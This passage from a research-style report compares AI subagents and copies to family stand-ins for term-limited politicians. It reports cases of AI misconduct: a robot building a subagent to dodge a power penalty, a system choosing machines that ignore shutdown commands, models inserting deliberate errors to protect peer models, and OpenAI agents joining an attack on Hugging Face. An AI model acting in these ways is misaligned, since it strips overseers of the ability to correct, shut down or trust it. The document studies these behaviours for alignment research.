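In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns its main reward by reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on its ability to reach a red button, which stands for power in general. Each turn of delay multiplies a button's value by a fixed factor, here taken to be 0.9. The red button starts eight turns away, so the robot's ability to reach it is initially worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. This version of the penalty compares the robot's ability with what it would have been if the robot had never acted.

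| Position | Robot's ability | Subagent's ability | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the start, no subagent | 0.43 | – | 0 |
| Robot one step from the red button | 0.90 | – | 0.47 |
| Robot at the start, subagent one step from the red button | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |

The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. To avoid the penalty, the robot must take a 28-turn detour, which reduces its main reward to 0.05. A subagent can take the short route in nine turns for a reward of 0.39, minus whatever is lost during the time needed to build the subagent.

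The trick works only if the robot gives up some control. If it could order the subagent to go to the red button, its own ability to reach the button would rise to 0.90 and the penalty would apply. A patron makes a similar trade when he gives up the legal powers of an office and relies on his wife to want what he wants. Armstrong does not make this comparison, but his example suggests that alignment matters most where the original has the least control.

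The formula in *Conservative Agency* has a simpler weakness, because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the original does nothing, the two Qs are equal and the penalty is zero, however powerful a subagent it has already created. Raising λ does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the penalty by adjusting λ as the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. Adjusting λ would not by itself make the penalty count a subagent's power.

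Armstrong's result has limits. In the version shown in the table, a subagent that actually headed for the red button would trigger the penalty, because the robot could then collect the red reward just by waiting. The subagent can therefore gain the power to do something without triggering the penalty, as long as it doesn't do it. Penalties for losing power also hold up better than penalties for gaining it. But he regards subagents as only the clearest example of a wider flaw, which is that any system able to restrict its own future actions can get around a penalty based on what it could do later.

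An obvious fix is to count the subagent's power too, much as Querubin counted the whole family, but this requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong imagines a robot that sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button. The boulder carries out the robot's plan, yet it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose differently. The Philippine constitution's drafters had a similar problem defining a dynasty. A definition of a subagent broad enough to cover every possible helper might also include people, which would give the system a reason to keep them weak.

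Turner published a reply three days after Armstrong's post. He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the system for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. A subagent that kept this penalty low would also keep the original system from doing its job better, so building one would have little point. Armstrong answered that once the subagent existed, the original could still avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Turner largely accepted this but expected a better design to fix it, as earlier redesigns had dealt with earlier objections. He also conceded that an objection that survives several redesigns is probably harder to resolve. Neither tested a subagent against the revised penalty during the exchange, which ended without a fix that both accepted.

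### Making new systems obey the same rule

Another approach is to require that any new system accept the same limits as its creator. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Armstrong was one of the co-authors. They set four minimum conditions:

- The system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
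- It must not manipulate or deceive them.
- It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.
- It must preserve their ability to correct it even as it changes itself or creates new systems, so it may create only systems that are also corrigible.

The fourth condition covers the subagent directly. A comparable term limit would bind anyone the outgoing president helped into office. Article 90 of Argentina's constitution does this only in part, and it did not cover Cristina Fernández de Kirchner in 2007.

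Soares and colleagues could not find a goal that would make a system meet the fourth condition. They examined a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the system's reward so that it expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. The system then gains nothing by using resources to protect the button, but it also has no reason to use them to include a shutdown command in the machines it builds.

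Suppose the system is writing software for construction machinery. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the paper:

| Software | Value if nobody presses the button | Value after a shutdown, before adjustment | Value after a shutdown, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore the shutdown command | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Machines obey it | 99 | 0 | 99 |

The adjustment cancels the loss of 1,000, so the system saves one point by choosing machines that ignore the command. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the loss. Telling the system to preserve shutdown above all else would also be a poor solution, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that the command worked.

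They also doubted penalties in general, including penalties for building systems without shutdown buttons, because a penalized system still has a reason to look for behavior that the wording of the penalty does not cover. Five years later, Armstrong published an example of such behavior, in which a system builds a subagent.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into a corrigible version of itself. The system predicts how much reward it would get if it could block a correction without penalty, and receives that amount when it accepts the correction. The method can be extended to any new systems that a corrigible system creates. The paper reports that agents learned the corrigible goals and behaved as intended in two gridworld experiments. Gridworlds are much simpler than settings where a system writes and launches other capable systems, so the fourth condition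 still lacks a demanding test.

### Whether a copy has the same aims

Two copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Given the same instructions and memory, they should behave very much alike, more so than any married couple.

Copies with identical weights can have rival aims if their goal refers to the system that holds it. If a system's goal is for the world to contain as many paper clips as possible, its copy shares that goal, which is met equally well whichever of them makes the clips. If the goal is instead "make as many paper clips as I can", the word "I" refers to a different system in each copy, and the two compete for steel. In the hand-back condition, a copy with the first goal has an s of 1, higher than any spouse's, while a copy with the second may have an s of 0.

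Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks goals of the second kind are likely to be the default. Training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself, since rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would teach it very little. But it is uncertain whether a system's goals will match what it was rewarded for, as Salib stresses elsewhere in the paper. For example, a language model trained to give helpful answers might have no goal about itself.

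Copies also diverge once people put them to use. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, their instructions give them opposing aims. A copy that keeps a memory of its work will accumulate information the others lack. Further training changes a copy's weights, so that it is no longer a copy. A user can reverse a copy's aims with a single instruction, whereas a spouse's interests drift over years.

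Salib's main argument is about improved successors, not copies. He challenges the common assumption that a capable AI system would make itself more capable as soon as it could. An improved version might have different goals and be powerful enough to impose them, so the original would have the same reason to be wary of it that people have to be wary of advanced AI. He notes that words such as "fear" and "want" can be metaphors, because the argument only requires systems to act as if they had such attitudes.

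Giving the successor the same training objective would not remove the danger, because the two systems could still learn different goals. Training often teaches a system to value something that merely accompanied reward. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Chests always outnumbered keys during training. When researchers later put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, a system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor came to value casting it. The original cannot copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

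Salib concludes that a system would probably recognise this risk before it learned either to improve itself or to control the result, and so would choose not to improve itself. Rulers who avoid capable advisers have a similar worry. Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which AI systems gain these abilities, which he estimates from how hard each one seems. It also covers only what the systems would choose, and people may keep improving them regardless.

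An exact copy avoids the main danger because it needs no new training. The original's goals are already in its weights, so it can pass them on without being able to read them. Salib accepts that copies would have identical goals in this sense, but he raises the problem of goals that refer to "me" and notes that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members did not intend. A system with good reason to distrust an improved successor might therefore still rely on a copy, provided its goal was about the world rather than itself and there were few enough copies to coordinate.

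### How models treat their copies in experiments

If models favour their copies, they should cooperate more with systems they believe to be like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who is certain that the other will make the same choice cooperates, because 3 points is better than 1.

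The researchers told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached somewhere between 60% and 80% |
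| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

Six of the nine models cooperated fully with a player described as 100% similar, while two of the other three did not cooperate with it at all. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the players' combined welfare. Their cooperation looks more like a calculation about what a similar player would do than like family loyalty, and it might disappear in a game where matching the other player's choice did not raise a model's own payoff.

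The similarity score in this test was also only a number in the instructions. Three of the models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and in further tests Gemini and Claude responded to random scores. A model that behaves this way is responding to the suggestion of similarity, whether or not it is true. Kundu and colleagues point out that a true copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, which is rare in practice. They also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, rather than on whether the two were the same model.

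*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier study of simulated markets, which similarly found that pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than pairs of models from different companies. It also cites Papachristou and Yuan (2025), who found that language models building networks preferred links to models like themselves. So models may associate more readily with similar models without cooperating with them any better.

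Protecting another system is different from cooperating with it for gain. Potter and colleagues found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that all the models they tested sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. The models included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their misconduct included deliberate errors in their answers.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, confirmed the effect and found it stronger when the two systems had worked together well. It also found no significant difference in how far the models went to protect an AI agent facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. If models protect a human colleague about as readily as another AI, the behaviour is poor evidence that they favour other AIs, let alone their own copies, and a preference for cooperative colleagues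 would also explain it.

The best-known case of many agents acting together outside the laboratory is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in. If all 1,200 ran the same model, identical weights did not make them act alike. The count alone does not establish that they ran the same model, and differences in instructions or circumstances could also explain why only some joined.

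At least one agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Of the other 500 or so that stayed out, some may also have refused, while others may not have known about the plan or may have been busy with other work. The incident shows that a large group of agents can act together without unanimity, but it is weak evidence about loyalty between copies.

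### Where the comparison with families breaks down

The AI literature describes the gap in the power penalty, the rule for new systems and the problem of goals that refer to "me". This report adds the comparisons with spouses, constitutions and elections, which fail in several ways.

A leader has one spouse and perhaps a handful of suitable relatives, while an AI system with enough computing power could have thousands of copies. Losing one copy would matter little, whereas Lurleen Wallace's death ended her husband's control of Alabama. But copies are much less varied than people, so if one misreads an instruction or refuses a task, many of the others may do the same.

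A copy of an AI system does not have to win an election, but it does need computers and permission to use them. The companies that control these are in a stronger position than voters, since they can refuse to run the copy or switch it off without waiting for the next election. Unlike voters considering a president's wife, they can also test the copy in many situations beforehand.

Most of the reasons to expect loyalty from a spouse, such as a joint bank account, children and the fear of going to prison together, do not apply to a copy. Any loyalty a copy has must come from its weights and instructions, so we cannot use evidence about real couples to judge how reliable it would be. For example, Nancy Cuenco returned a seat in Congress to her husband, but that has no bearing on whether one copy of a model would give up computing power to another.

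Finally, a term limit removes the patron from office, but an AI system can keep running alongside its copies. A copy may have no date by which it must hand power back, so the main question under a consecutive limit, whether the stand-in will give the office back, may never arise. Nicaragua is the closest family case, because Ortega stayed in office while Murillo became more powerful than he was, but only two people shared power there. With many copies running at once, it may be impossible to say which one is the patron, and a limit would have to apply to what all of them can do together.
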